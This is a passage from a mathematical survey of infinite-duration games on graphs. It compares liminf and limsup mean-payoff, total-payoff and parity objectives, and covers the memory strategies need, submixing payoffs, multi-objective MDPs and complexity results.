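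This strategy uses finite memory, but Player 1 has to remember the current path with its cycles removed, and there can be exponentially many such paths. In the infinite game, the players don't need this memory. Żyndul (2026) proves that if the finite game also counts the rewards on the way to the cycle, optimal play needs exponential memory in some games, and deciding whether the value is at least 0 is PSPACE-complete, hence at least as hard as any problem in NP.

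### Shuffling two plays

A more general way to remove memory compares a play with the parts from which a player could have put it together. To *shuffle* two infinite reward sequences, cut each into finite pieces and take pieces from the two in turn, keeping the order within each sequence. Dantam and Mayr (2026), in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, give these definitions:

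- A payoff is *submixing* if the payoff of a shuffle is never above the larger of the payoffs of the two original sequences.
- A payoff is *inverse-submixing* if the payoff of a shuffle is never below the smaller of the two.

Let z be a shuffle of x and y. If the first n rewards of z consist of i rewards from x and j from y, then

MPₙ(z) = (i/n) · MPᵢ(x) + (j/n) · MPⱼ(y).

So each average of z is a weighted mean of an average of x and an average of y. Let A be the larger of limsup MP(x) and limsup MP(y). For every δ > 0, the averages of x and y are eventually below A + δ. Since i and j both tend to infinity, so are the averages of z. Hence limsup MP(z) ≤ A, which makes the limsup average submixing. The same argument, with A the smaller of liminf MP(x) and liminf MP(y) and the averages eventually above A − δ, shows that the liminf average is inverse-submixing.

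The liminf average is not submixing, and the limsup average is not inverse-submixing. Let x be the sequence of doubling blocks of 1s and 0s from the previous section, whose running average has liminf 1/3 and limsup 2/3. Let y be x with 0 and 1 swapped, whose running average has the same liminf and limsup. Alternating rewards from x and y gives one 1 and one 0 in every pair, so the average of the shuffle converges to 1/2. This is higher than the liminf average of both sequences and lower than their limsup average.

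Hugo Gimbert and Edon Kelmendi proved that if a payoff is prefix-independent and submixing, the player who maximises it has an optimal deterministic memoryless strategy in every finite turn-based stochastic game. Here is the idea of the proof for games without chance. Suppose the play starts in a state s where Player 1 has two edges, e and f. Player 2 prepares a good strategy for the game without f and another for the game without e. Each time Player 1 leaves s through e, Player 2 resumes the strategy for the game without f, ignoring what happened after moves through f. Each time Player 1 leaves through f, Player 2 resumes the other strategy, ignoring what happened after moves through e.

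The resulting play is a shuffle of two plays, one from each of the smaller games. By submixing, its payoff is at most the larger of the two games' values, up to an arbitrarily small error. (If Player 1 uses one of the edges only finitely often, we can ignore the pieces from that edge's game by prefix-independence.) Player 1 therefore loses nothing by giving up one of the edges, and can repeat this until each of Player 1's states has a single edge left. The proof is harder in games with chance, because a strategy that is good on average can be bad after an unlucky history. Gimbert and Kelmendi therefore first prove that some near-optimal strategies remain near-optimal after every history.

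The theorem covers Player 1 in the limsup game. It also covers Player 2 in the liminf game, because negating the rewards turns Player 2's aim into maximising a limsup. The cycle argument then transfers each strategy to the other limit, so both players have optimal memoryless strategies for both payoffs, which is the theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski. For inverse-submixing payoffs in general, there is only a weaker result, which transfers finite-memory strategies from MDPs to games.

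### Mean payoff with chance

Gillette stated in 1957 that optimal memoryless strategies also exist in finite MDPs and finite turn-based stochastic games. His proof contained an error, which Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman repaired in 1969.

If the graph also has random moves, fixing memoryless strategies for both players produces a finite Markov chain instead of a cycle. Its running average converges with probability 1, though the limit may depend on the part of the graph in which the chain ends up. Let v be the value of the limsup game, where payoffs are now expected values, and let σ be an optimal memoryless strategy for Player 1. Once σ is fixed, Player 2 faces a finite MDP, and by the theorem of Gimbert and Kelmendi, some memoryless strategy minimizes the expected liminf. Against σ, this strategy produces a Markov chain in which liminf and limsup agree with probability 1, and the expected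 limsup is at least v. So σ also guarantees v in the liminf game, and the two games have the same value.

The same argument works if Player 1 maximises the probability of meeting a mean-payoff threshold instead of the expected average. The limsup conditions are submixing for Player 1, and the negations of the liminf conditions are submixing for Player 2. Liminf and limsup therefore give equal probabilities, and memoryless strategies are optimal.

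An older way to prove that optimal memoryless strategies exist uses *discounting*. For a discount factor β between 0 and 1, the discounted payoff is r₁ + βr₂ + β²r₃ + …, so later rewards count for less. Both players have optimal memoryless strategies for this payoff. Whether a given pair of memoryless strategies is optimal depends on the signs of finitely many rational functions of β, which change sign only finitely often. Some pair is therefore optimal for all β close enough to 1. Such strategies are called *Blackwell optimal*, and they are also optimal for the mean payoff.

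In the example with three states, Player 2 always moves from b to c, whatever β is. Starting in a, repeating the round trip through b forever is worth (3 − 5β)/(1 − β³), and repeating the one directly through c is worth 1/(1 − β²). The two are equal at β ≈ 0.38. Player 1 takes the immediate reward of 3 when β is smaller than this, and moves to c, as in the mean-payoff game, when β is larger. The critical β can be much closer to 1 in other games. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, cite a result that it can be exponentially close to 1 with a single chance state and only one player.

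### How hard the games are to solve

Memoryless strategies also provide short proofs of who wins. A suitable memoryless strategy for Player 1 proves that the value is at least v, because a fast algorithm can find the lowest average of any cycle that the strategy leaves to Player 2. A memoryless strategy for Player 2 can prove in the same way that the value is below v. Without chance, deciding whether the value is at least v is therefore in both NP and co-NP. Zwick and Mike Paterson gave an algorithm in 1996 that is fast when the rewards are small integers, and asked whether one exists whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits of the rewards. In March 2026, Ohlmann wrote in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* that no deterministic algorithm with subexponential running time was yet known.

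This changed within a few months. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of papers produced by an unreleased OpenAI model, lists quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. For stochastic mean-payoff games with an input of length L, the running time bound is 2 to a power of order (log L)², which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. At about the same time, Soleymani and Farina (*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, 2026) obtained a quasipolynomial bound by a different method. They compute fixed points of maps that shrink the largest coordinate difference between any two points, and the equations for discounted games have this form.

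In November, Lu and colleagues solved games without chance states in polynomial time, thirty years after Zwick and Paterson posed the question. Their algorithm handles k chance states in N^O(2ᵏ) operations, where N measures the number of states and edges, so it is polynomial for every fixed k. It replaces one chance state at a time with a terminal state of unknown value and determines that value from the rest of the game. Lu and colleagues define the mean payoff with a liminf and Dorfman and Zwick with a limsup, but both solve the same games. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information and any number of chance states.

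Dorfman and Zwick showed in October that finding optimal strategies when the values are known is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as solving the game from scratch. If the biases are also known, the strategies are easy to find.

### Total payoff without chance

The cycle argument determines the sum up to a constant C = 2W(N − 1), which does not affect the average but can affect the total payoff. If the mean-payoff value v is positive, Player 1 can make the sum tend to +∞, and if v is negative, Player 2 can make it tend to −∞. If v = 0, Player 1 can keep the sum at or above −C forever, and Player 2 can keep it at or below C. The liminf and limsup total payoffs can therefore have different values only when v = 0.

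In finite games without chance, eight of the twelve conditions from the previous section thus reduce to two. Player 1 wins the strict mean-payoff conditions and the two conditions with TP = +∞ exactly when v > 0. Player 1 wins the non-strict mean-payoff conditions and the two conditions with TP > −∞ exactly when v ≥ 0. The four conditions with threshold 0 for the total payoff remain different, even on a single cycle where nobody has a choice:

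| Rewards, repeated forever | Sums | liminf TP | limsup TP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0 | 1 |
| −1, 1 | −1, 0, −1, 0, … | −1 | 0 |
| 1, −2, 1 | 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, … | −1 | 1 |

The cycle with rewards 1 and then −1 satisfies limsup TP > 0 but fails liminf TP > 0. If the order is reversed, it satisfies limsup TP ≥ 0 but fails liminf TP ≥ 0. The mean payoff is 0 in all three rows.

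For total payoff, the choice of limit affects the value but not the memory players need. Gimbert and Wiesław Zielonka proved in 2004 that both players have optimal memoryless strategies for total payoff in finite games without chance, under either limit. The theorem about submixing payoffs does not give this result, because total payoff is neither prefix-independent nor submixing. It is not submixing because shuffling two copies of 1, 0, 0, 0, … gives a total payoff of 2, although each copy has a total payoff of 1.

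The case of a player who repeatedly chooses between two cycles at the same state shows why memoryless play is enough. If either cycle has a positive sum, a player who wants a high total payoff repeats it and gets +∞. If both sums are negative, every choice leads to −∞. If one is 0 and the other negative, the player does best to repeat the cycle with sum 0. If both are 0, the running total within each cycle has a peak and a trough, measured from the cycle's start. Using both cycles infinitely often gives the higher peak as limsup and the lower trough as liminf. The player gets the same limsup by repeating the cycle with the higher peak, and at least as good a liminf by repeating the cycle with the higher trough. The same argument with all signs reversed covers a player who wants a low total payoff.

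Gimbert and Zielonka later turned such observations into an exact criterion, described in *Games Where You Can Play Optimally with Arena-Independent Finite Memory* (Bouyer, Le Roux and colleagues, 2020). Both players have optimal memoryless strategies on all finite arenas without chance exactly when both players' preferences are *monotone* and *selective*. Roughly, monotone means that putting the same beginning in front of two plays never reverses which one is preferred, and selective means that mixing cycles is never better than the best of the cycles. Total payoff is monotone because the same beginning adds the same amount to both plays.

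### Total payoff with chance

When the aim is to maximise the probability of a total payoff of at least 0, adding the same rewards before two options can reverse which one is better, as with the safe and risky exits earlier. In another finite MDP, this puts a controller without memory at a disadvantage. The first reward is 0 or −1, each with probability 1/2, and both outcomes lead to the same state. From there, the controller either stops, with reward 0 forever, or takes a fair gamble that gives +1 or −1 and then stops.

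| Reward from chance | Probability of winning by stopping | Probability of winning by gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| −1 | 0 | 1/2 |

A controller without memory must act the same way in both cases. Always stopping, always gambling, and randomising between the two each win with probability 1/2. A controller that remembers the reward with one bit can stop after 0 and gamble after −1, which wins with probability (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4. In this MDP every play ends with reward 0 forever, so the total payoff converges and its liminf and limsup are equal.

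In other finite MDPs, the choice between liminf and limsup matters a great deal for total payoff. In a finite Markov chain where a fair coin adds +1 or −1 to the sum at every step, the average converges to 0 with probability 1, but the sum swings ever more widely, with liminf TP = −∞ and limsup TP = +∞.

Now suppose the play begins with a reward of −1 and the controller can stop the coin tosses at any time, after which all rewards are 0. For limsup TP ≥ 0, the memoryless strategy of tossing forever wins almost surely, because a fair random walk reaches 0 infinitely often with probability 1. For liminf TP ≥ 0, tossing forever loses almost surely, but a controller with a reward counter can win almost surely by tossing until the sum reaches 0 and then stopping.

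No finite-memory strategy wins almost surely for the liminf condition, even with randomisation. If the strategy continues forever with positive probability, the sum has liminf −∞ on almost all of those plays, so the strategy loses them. Otherwise it stops with probability 1, and because it has only finitely many memory states, the expected number of tosses is finite. Because the tosses are fair, the expected sum at the time of stopping equals the initial −1, so the sum is negative with positive probability.

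Finite memory is enough to get arbitrarily close to probability 1. The controller can toss until the sum reaches 0 or −m, then stop. Starting from −1, the walk reaches 0 first with probability 1 − 1/m, and the controller needs to distinguish only the m − 1 sums in between.

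## Several conditions at once on a finite graph

A controller often has to manage several quantities, such as a computer system's speed and its power consumption. We can model this by giving each edge one reward per quantity. Player 1 must meet a threshold for every running average in the same play. With two averages, liminf and limsup can already give different results on a two-state graph where Player 1 makes all the moves.

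### Two loops and two averages

Velner, Chatterjee and colleagues (2012) study a graph with two states, a and b, in *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games*. State a has a loop with reward (2, 0), and state b has a loop with reward (0, 2). The edges from a to b and from b to a have reward (0, 0).

Suppose Player 1 takes the loop k times in each state before crossing. A full round then has 2k + 2 edges and adds 2k to both sums, so both averages converge to k/(k + 1). This is 1/2 for k = 1 and 0.9 for k = 9. No fixed k reaches 1, because the crossings take up a fixed share of the steps.

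Player 1 can reach 1 in both coordinates by staying longer in each round, taking each loop once in round 1, twice in round 2, and so on. After n rounds the play has lasted n(n + 3) steps and both sums are n(n + 1), so both averages are (n + 1)/(n + 3). During the next round one sum gets ahead of the other by at most 2(n + 1), which is negligible compared with n² steps. Both averages therefore converge to 1, and the play reaches the liminf threshold (1, 1). Player 1 cannot do better in both coordinates, because every edge adds at most 2 to the two sums together, so the two averages never add up to more than 2.

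Under limsup the two averages can be high at different times. Suppose Player 1 arrives in a for the nth time after L steps and then takes the loop nL times. The first average is then at least 2nL/(L + nL) = 2n/(n + 1), which is 1.8 for n = 9, while the second is at most 2/(n + 1). Player 1 then moves to b and does the same there. Both averages come arbitrarily close to 2 infinitely often, so the play reaches the limsup threshold (2, 2), the highest possible, while its liminf is (0, 0).

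The table shows what Player 1 needs to reach each pair of thresholds. "Finite" means a finite-memory strategy is enough. "Liminf" means Player 1 can reach the pair under either limit, but only with infinite memory. "Limsup" means Player 1 can reach the pair only under limsup.

| Second threshold | First: 0 | First: 1/2 | First: 1 | First: 3/2 | First: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | finite | limsup | limsup | limsup | limsup |
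| 3/2 | finite | liminf | limsup | limsup | limsup |
| 1 | finite | finite | liminf | limsup | limsup |
| 1/2 | finite | finite | finite | liminf | limsup |
| 0 | finite | finite | finite | finite | finite |

The liminf thresholds form a triangle and the limsup thresholds form the whole square. Finite memory achieves every threshold in the triangle except those on the slanted side, where it achieves only the corners (2, 0) and (0, 2), with Player 1 staying in one loop forever. So a player with finite memory can get as close as desired to every liminf threshold. This fails for limsup, because finite memory never gets both averages above 1.

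### Limsup conditions against an opponent

Velner and colleagues also solve the games in which Player 2 controls some of the states. Their results concern finite graphs without chance, with threshold 0 for every average:

| Player 1's conditions | Deciding who wins | Memory for Player 1 | Memory for Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all limsup | in NP and co-NP | infinite | none |
| all liminf | co-NP-complete | infinite | none |
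| some liminf, some limsup | co-NP-complete | infinite | none |
| either limit, Player 1 has finite memory | co-NP-complete | exponential | none |

("Co-NP-complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in co-NP.)

With limsup conditions, Player 1 can work on one average at a time. Suppose that for each average Player 1 has, from every state, a strategy that wins the game in which only that average counts. Player 1 chooses a tolerance α and follows the strategy for the first average until that average is at least −2α. Player 1 then does the same for each of the other averages in turn, halves α and starts again.

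Let L be the number of steps before one of these phases and W the largest absolute reward. Player 1 ends the phase once it has lasted some m ≥ LW/α steps and the average within it is at least −α. The total is then at least −LW − αm, which is at least −2αm, so the average over the whole play so far is at least −2α. Every phase ends, because a phase that went on forever would have a limsup average of at most −α, while Player 1 is following a strategy that guarantees at least 0.

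Player 1 may be able to win for each average separately from the start state but not for all of them at once. For example, suppose Player 1 begins by choosing between a state with the loop (1, −1) and a state with the loop (−1, 1). Either choice wins for one average and loses for the other. The algorithm therefore removes all states from which Player 2 wins for some single average, solves the remaining game again, and repeats this until no such states remain. Player 1 wins from all states that are left.

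With N states and k averages, this requires solving at most about kN games with a single average. Velner and colleagues pointed out that a polynomial-time algorithm for one average would therefore give one for any number of limsup conditions. Lu and colleagues found such an algorithm for games without chance in November 2026, so the limsup problem in the first row of the table is now solvable in polynomial time.

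### Why liminf conditions are harder

For liminf conditions, the phases don't work, because the other averages may fall while Player 1 raises one of them. Velner and colleagues turn a logical formula into a game to show how hard it can be to balance the averages. The formula is a list of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", where x, not-y and z are *literals*. It is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one literal in every clause true.

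In each round of the game, Player 1 picks a clause, Player 2 picks a literal from that clause, and the token returns to the start. Each literal has its own average. When Player 2 picks x, the sum for x goes up by 1 and the sum for not-x goes down by 1.

If the formula is satisfiable, Player 2 fixes a satisfying assignment and always picks a true literal, so the sums for false literals never rise. With n variables there are n true literals, so at any time Player 2 has picked the same true literal in at least 1/n of the rounds so far. A round has three steps, so the average for that literal's negation is about −1/(3n) or lower. Since there are finitely many literals, the average for at least one false literal is this low infinitely often, and Player 1 loses under liminf.

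If the formula is unsatisfiable, every memoryless strategy of Player 2 picks some x in one clause and not-x in another. Player 1 alternates between these two clauses, and the rewards cancel. Player 2 has a memoryless winning strategy whenever it has any winning strategy, so Player 1 wins. Deciding who wins the liminf game is therefore co-NP-hard, because deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is co-NP-complete.

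Under limsup the same game is easy. Player 1 can stop the average for x from falling below 0 in the long run by repeating any clause that doesn't contain not-x. So if every literal is missing from at least one clause, Player 1 can win for each average separately, and hence for all of them at once, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

The liminf problem is in co-NP because a memoryless strategy for Player 2 is a short proof that Player 1 loses. Once this strategy is fixed, only Player 1 has choices. Player 1 then wins exactly when they can reach a part of the graph in which every state is reachable from every other and some cycles, repeated suitable numbers of times, add up to at least 0 in every coordinate. Linear programming can check this in polynomial time. The cycles need not touch each other, because Player 1 can stay on each one for longer and longer, which makes the travel between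 them negligible, as with the loops at a and b. With finite memory, the travel still affects the average, so the cycles must combine into a single closed walk.

Velner and colleagues prove that if one condition uses limsup and all the others use liminf, Player 1 wins exactly when Player 1 would win with liminf everywhere. If Player 2 wins the game with liminf everywhere, Player 2 has a memoryless strategy ensuring that at every late enough step, some average is below a fixed level −c. If the limsup average returns close to 0 infinitely often, another average must be below −c at those steps. One of the other averages is therefore below −c infinitely often, so its liminf is negative. This extends the result for a single average, where the liminf and limsup conditions always have the same winner.

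### Several total payoffs

With one total payoff on a finite graph, Player 1 can keep the sum above some finite level exactly when Player 1 can keep the average at or above 0. Chatterjee and colleagues show with two small graphs that this connection breaks down in several dimensions:

- A single state has the loops (1, −2) and (−2, 1). Player 1 can repeat one loop until its positive coordinate is back above 0, then switch to the other loop, with longer and longer stays. This satisfies limsup TP ≥ 0 in both coordinates. But every step lowers the total of the two sums by 1, so at every step one of the averages is at most −1/2, and liminf MP ≥ 0 fails in at least one coordinate.
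- Two states have the loops (−1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and both crossing edges have reward (−1, −1, −1). Growing stays bring all three averages to 0. But if Player 1 crosses infinitely often, the third sum tends to −∞, and otherwise the first or the second does.

Chatterjee and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide who wins a game with five total-payoff conditions, whether the conditions use liminf or limsup. The proof starts from *two-counter machines*, simple programs that can increase and decrease two counters and test them for zero. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it eventually halts.

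Player 1 has to simulate the machine step by step. If the counters hold c₁ and c₂ after v steps, the five sums are c₁, −c₁, c₂, −c₂ and −v. Player 2 can interrupt when Player 1 cheats. If Player 1 lets the first counter become negative, Player 2 moves to a state with the loop (0, 1, 1, 1, 1). The first sum then stays negative, so Player 1 loses. If Player 1 wrongly claims that the first counter is zero, Player 2 moves to a state with the loop (1, 0, 1, 1, 1), and the second sum stays at the negative value −c₁. Player 2 can use two more such states to check the second counter. If Player 2 interrupts without a reason, none of the sums stays negative and Player 1 wins.

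The fifth sum can rise during the simulation only after the machine has halted, when the play enters the loop (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The machine can be built so that both counters are 0 at that point. If the machine never halts, the fifth sum tends to −∞. Player 1 therefore wins exactly when the machine halts. The argument holds for both liminf and limsup. Once the play enters one of the loops, every sum stays constant or tends to +∞. If the play never enters a loop, the first four sums may oscillate, but the fifth tends to −∞, so Player 1 loses.

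### Several averages with chance

In an MDP with several long-run averages, the controller may want high expected averages or a high probability that every average meets its threshold. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives*, find that these two aims need different kinds of strategies.

For expected averages, a controller may need both memory and randomisation. Suppose state a has a loop with weight (2, 0) and an exit to state b, which has a loop with weight (0, 2) and no way back. The controller can get the expected averages (1, 1) by tossing a fair coin once, at the start, to decide whether to stay in a forever or leave. It needs one bit of memory to record that the toss has happened. A controller without memory must leave a with the same probability at every step. If this probability is positive, the play eventually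 leaves a with probability 1 and the result is (0, 2). If it is zero, the result is (2, 0). A deterministic controller, with or without memory, also gets one of these two results.

Brázdil and colleagues prove that randomised finite-memory strategies are enough for expected averages. They also give an MDP where every memoryless strategy falls short of the best result by at least a fixed amount. This example refutes a claim in an earlier paper.

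If the aim is instead to meet liminf thresholds with the highest possible probability, the controller may need infinite memory, as it does for the threshold (1, 1) in the graph with two loops. But randomised memoryless strategies can get arbitrarily close to the thresholds. In that graph, a controller who crosses with probability ε at every step takes each loop (1 − ε)/ε times on average between crossings, and both averages converge to 1 − ε with probability 1. Under limsup, such strategies cannot get close to (2, 2), because with finite memory the liminf and limsup are equal with probability 1.

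For both aims, polynomial-time algorithms decide whether the controller can achieve a given combination of averages. The best trade-offs form the *Pareto curve*, where the controller can improve one average only by lowering another. Brázdil and colleagues show that the controller can achieve every point on this curve exactly. Approximating the curve to within ε takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and in 1/ε, but exponential in the number of averages.

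Chatterjee and Doyen (2016), in *Perfect-Information Stochastic Games with Generalized Mean-Payoff Objectives*, explain why memory helps so little in MDPs. With finite memory, each average depends only on how often the play uses each edge in the long run. A memoryless controller can imitate these frequencies by choosing each edge with the matching probability. Randomised memoryless strategies therefore achieve the same probability of meeting all thresholds as the best finite-memory strategies, for both liminf and limsup.

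With both an opponent and chance, and infinite memory allowed for Player 1, the liminf and limsup problems differ in the same way as without chance. Chatterjee and Doyen prove that the liminf problem is co-NP-complete and that the limsup problem is in both NP and co-NP. For limsup, Player 1 again works on the averages in turn, but each phase reaches its target only with probability close to 1, and these probabilities must tend to 1 as the play goes on.

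### Mean payoff with a parity condition

Player 1 may also have to combine a high average with a requirement on which states the play visits. A *parity condition* gives each state a number, its *colour*, and a play satisfies it if the highest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. With colours 1 and 2 this is the Büchi condition for the states of colour 2, and with colours 0 and 1 it is the co-Büchi condition for the states of colour 1. On finite graphs, a parity condition alone requires no memory, even in stochastic games.

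When a parity condition is combined with a mean payoff condition, the threshold matters. Let state a have colour 1 and a loop with reward 0. An edge with reward −1 leads from a to state b, which has colour 2, and an edge with reward 0 leads back. To satisfy the parity condition, the controller has to visit b infinitely often, and each visit adds −1 to the total payoff. If the other condition is liminf MP ≥ 0, the controller can win by visiting b at longer and longer intervals, so that the negative rewards become as rare as in the earlier play with −1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Winning requires infinite memory, because a finite-memory strategy that visits b infinitely often does so with a positive long-run frequency, which makes the average negative.

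With liminf MP > 0, finite memory is enough, because the average can stay positive despite regular visits to b if they are far enough apart. Suppose we change the loop at a to reward 1 and the edge from a to b to reward −M, for some large whole number M. If the controller takes the loop m times before each visit to b, the average is (m − M)/(m + 2), which is positive for every m > M. A deterministic controller has to count to more than M, since repeating a memory state during a stay in a would keep the play there forever. The number of memory states can therefore be exponential in the size of the description of the game when rewards are written in binary. For example, M = 1,000,000 takes only 20 binary digits.

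A controller that randomises does not need to count, so it needs no memory. If it leaves with probability p each time it is at a, the average is (1 − (M + 1)p)/(1 + p) with probability 1. This average is positive when p is smaller than 1/(M + 1).

Dantam and Mayr prove that in every finite MDP, if the controller can satisfy a parity condition and liminf MP > 0 almost surely, a randomised memoryless strategy can do so too, even with several mean payoffs. Gimbert, Youssouf Oualhadj and Soumya Paul show that exponential memory is always enough for deterministic strategies and sometimes necessary.

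The proof uses *end components*, sets of states in which the controller can remain forever and still get from any state to any other. Under any strategy, the states that a play visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. An end component is *good* if its highest colour is even and the controller can keep all averages positive inside it. In a good end component, some randomised memoryless strategy keeps all averages positive and uses every edge with positive probability, so it visits the highest colour infinitely often. Outside the good end components, the controller follows a deterministic memoryless strategy that reaches one of them with probability 1.

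### The same condition against an opponent

Against an opponent, randomisation no longer replaces memory completely. Dantam and Mayr construct a game in which each round begins with Player 2 choosing an even number x from 2, 4, …, 2n, which gives reward −(x − 1). Player 1 answers with an odd number y from 1, 3, …, 2n − 1, which gives reward y + 1. The chosen numbers are also the colours of the states that the play visits, and the other two states have colour 1. For n = 3, the total reward of a round is:

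| Player 2 chooses | Player 1 answers 1 | Player 1 answers 3 | Player 1 answers 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3, highest colour odd | 5, highest colour odd |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 3, highest colour odd |
| 6 | −3 | −1 | 1 |

If Player 1 always answers x − 1, every round gives reward 1 and the highest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. This takes n memory states, one for each choice of Player 2. With fewer than n memory states, Player 1 cannot guarantee any positive probability of winning, even with randomisation and even if Player 2 cannot see the memory.

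To see why, suppose Player 2 always chooses 2. Player 1 then needs a memory state in which the only possible answer is 1, since otherwise higher odd numbers would keep occurring. If Player 2 always chooses 4, answering only with 1 loses a point every round, so Player 1 needs a second memory state, in which the only possible answers are 1 and 3. In the same way, each higher even number requires one more memory state, for n states in total.

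Dantam and Mayr also prove that as many memory states as there are even colours are always enough to win almost surely, provided that Player 1 can do so at all. Their construction handles the colours one by one, starting from the highest. If the highest colour is odd, Player 1 needs no additional memory to avoid it in the long run. If it is even, Player 1 uses one additional memory state to switch between two phases:

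1. Player 1 mostly plays for a high average but moves towards the highest colour with a small probability wherever this is possible. At every step, there is also a small probability that the phase ends.
2. When the phase ends in a part of the game where Player 1 cannot force a visit to the highest colour, Player 1 follows a winning strategy for this part, which has fewer colours. If Player 2 leaves this part, Player 1 returns to the first phase.

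Player 2 can end the second phase while the sum of its rewards is still negative, so the first phase must be long enough to make up for this loss. A deterministic player would count the steps, but here Player 1 can instead change memory state at random with a small probability. It is an open question whether random choices of edges are enough when memory updates are deterministic.

The number of memory states that Player 1 needs in the worst case for liminf MP > 0 with parity is thus:

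| Strategies | MDPs | Stochastic games |
|---|---|---|
| deterministic | exponential | at most doubly exponential |
| randomised | 1 | the number of even colours |

### Lifting strategies from MDPs to games

The doubly exponential bound comes from a theorem by Gimbert and Kelmendi. The theorem applies to payoffs that are prefix-independent and inverse-submixing, meaning that a shuffle of two plays is never worse than the worse of the two. If Player 1 has an optimal finite-memory strategy for such a payoff in every finite MDP, then Player 1 also has one in every finite turn-based stochastic game. Any combination of liminf mean-payoff conditions and a parity condition has both properties. Two limsup conditions together are not inverse-submixing, because a shuffle of two plays with high limsup averages can have a lower limsup average.

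Suppose Player 2 controls k states with at most d edges each. Player 1 remembers which edge Player 2 took last in each of these states. This record is a memoryless strategy for Player 2, and Player 1 follows a strategy that is optimal against it. Whenever the record changes, Player 1 switches to the strategy for the new record and resumes it where it last stopped. Roughly, the play is a shuffle of plays that are each good enough for Player 1, so the whole play is good enough too.

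The record takes about k·log₂ d bits. There are up to dᵏ prepared strategies, and if each needs p bits of its own, Player 1 has to store another dᵏ·p bits. The number of memory states can therefore be doubly exponential in the size of the game. If the strategies in MDPs are memoryless, p is 0 and the number of memory states is about dᵏ.

Dantam and Mayr show that this exponential number is sometimes unavoidable. In each round of their game, Player 2 makes k binary choices, and then Player 1 does the same. The payoff has 2k coordinates, grouped in k pairs. Each player's ith choice adds (1, −1) or (−1, 1) to the ith pair, and every round also adds 2⁻²ᵏ to each coordinate. Player 1 can ensure liminf MP > 0 in every coordinate by cancelling each of Player 2's choices, which takes k bits of memory, or 2ᵏ memory states. If Player 2's choices were random with known probabilities, Player 1 could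 match their frequencies without any memory.

Suppose Player 1 has only m < 2ᵏ memory states, and Player 2 picks one of the 2ᵏ sequences of choices and repeats it forever. In any one memory state, the probabilities of Player 1's possible answers add up to 1, so the long-run probabilities of cancelling each sequence correctly add up to at most m over all 2ᵏ sequences. For at least one sequence, Player 1 therefore makes a mistake with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ. Some wrong answer then has probability at least 2⁻²ᵏ, and it lowers some coordinate by 2. The bonus makes up for only half of this loss, so the average in that coordinate is negative. Player 1 therefore cannot win almost surely, even if the memory is hidden from Player 2.

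Chatterjee and Doyen had used a similar game in 2016 to prove an exponential lower bound for the conditions MP ≥ 0. Their strategies could choose edges at random but had to update their memory deterministically.

Gimbert and Zielonka also prove that, for any payoff, if both players have optimal deterministic memoryless strategies in all finite MDPs, they also have them in all finite turn-based stochastic games. Dantam and Mayr show that the corresponding statement for randomised memoryless strategies is false. One counterexample is the condition that the mean payoff is exactly 0. Player 1 can win with a randomised memoryless strategy in MDPs, but may need one bit of memory against an opponent.

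In a more extreme counterexample, a game with two states, Player 1 needs infinite memory. Player 2 controls s₀, where each step gives reward −1, and Player 1 controls s₁, where each step gives reward 1. In both states, the player in control can stay or move to the other state. Player 1 wins if the play eventually stays in s₀ forever, or if it visits s₀ infinitely often and limsup TP > −∞. In MDPs with conditions of this form, both players have optimal randomised memoryless strategies.

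Player 1 can win with a reward counter by staying in s₁ until the sum is back at 0 and then returning to s₀. If Player 2 eventually stays in s₀ forever, Player 1 wins by the first part of the condition. Otherwise the sum returns to 0 infinitely often, and Player 1 wins by the second part.

Even a randomised finite-memory strategy cannot guarantee Player 1 any positive probability of winning. For such a strategy, let q be the smallest positive probability with which Player 1 ever leaves s₁. Player 2 then leaves s₀ with probability q/2 at each step. If Player 1 reaches a memory state in which the play stays in s₁ forever, Player 1 loses. Otherwise the play spends at least two thirds of its time in s₀, so the average is at most −1/3 and the sum tends to −∞.

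Chatterjee and Doyen study nearly the same game, with limsup MP ≥ 0 in place of limsup TP > −∞. They show that the game has no value when both players are restricted to finite memory. Against any finite-memory strategy of Player 1, Player 2 has a finite-memory strategy that wins by always staying in s₀ longer than Player 1 stays in s₁, and Player 1 can likewise beat any finite-memory strategy of Player 2 by staying longer in s₁.

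## Limsup conditions on infinite graphs without chance

On a finite graph without chance, neither player needs memory for a single mean-payoff or total-payoff condition. On an infinite graph, Player 1 may need infinite memory for any of the six limsup conditions, because Player 2 can cause arbitrarily large losses and Player 1 has to make up for them. But if the graph is finitely branching, Player 2 needs a long time to cause a large loss, and Player 1 can often win by counting steps.

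### The matching game

Bose and colleagues study a repeated version of their "match the number" game with two states, s and t. At s, Player 2 chooses a natural number i and moves to t with reward −i. At t, Player 1 chooses a natural number j and moves back to s with reward +j.

If Player 1 always answers with j = i + 2, the average after every round is 1. This satisfies limsup MP > 0, which implies the other five limsup conditions. Under liminf MP ≥ 0, Player 2 wins the same game by always choosing i so large that the next average is below −1. On a finite graph with a single mean payoff, the same player always wins under liminf and limsup.

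Player 1 cannot win with finite memory. In t, a finite-memory strategy has only finitely many possible answers. If J is the largest of them, Player 2 chooses J + 2 every time, and each round lowers the sum by at least 2. The average is therefore at most −1 after every step, so Player 1 fails even limsup MP ≥ 0, the weakest of the six conditions.

As in the one-round version, adding a step counter does not help, because a round takes two steps whatever number Player 2 picks.

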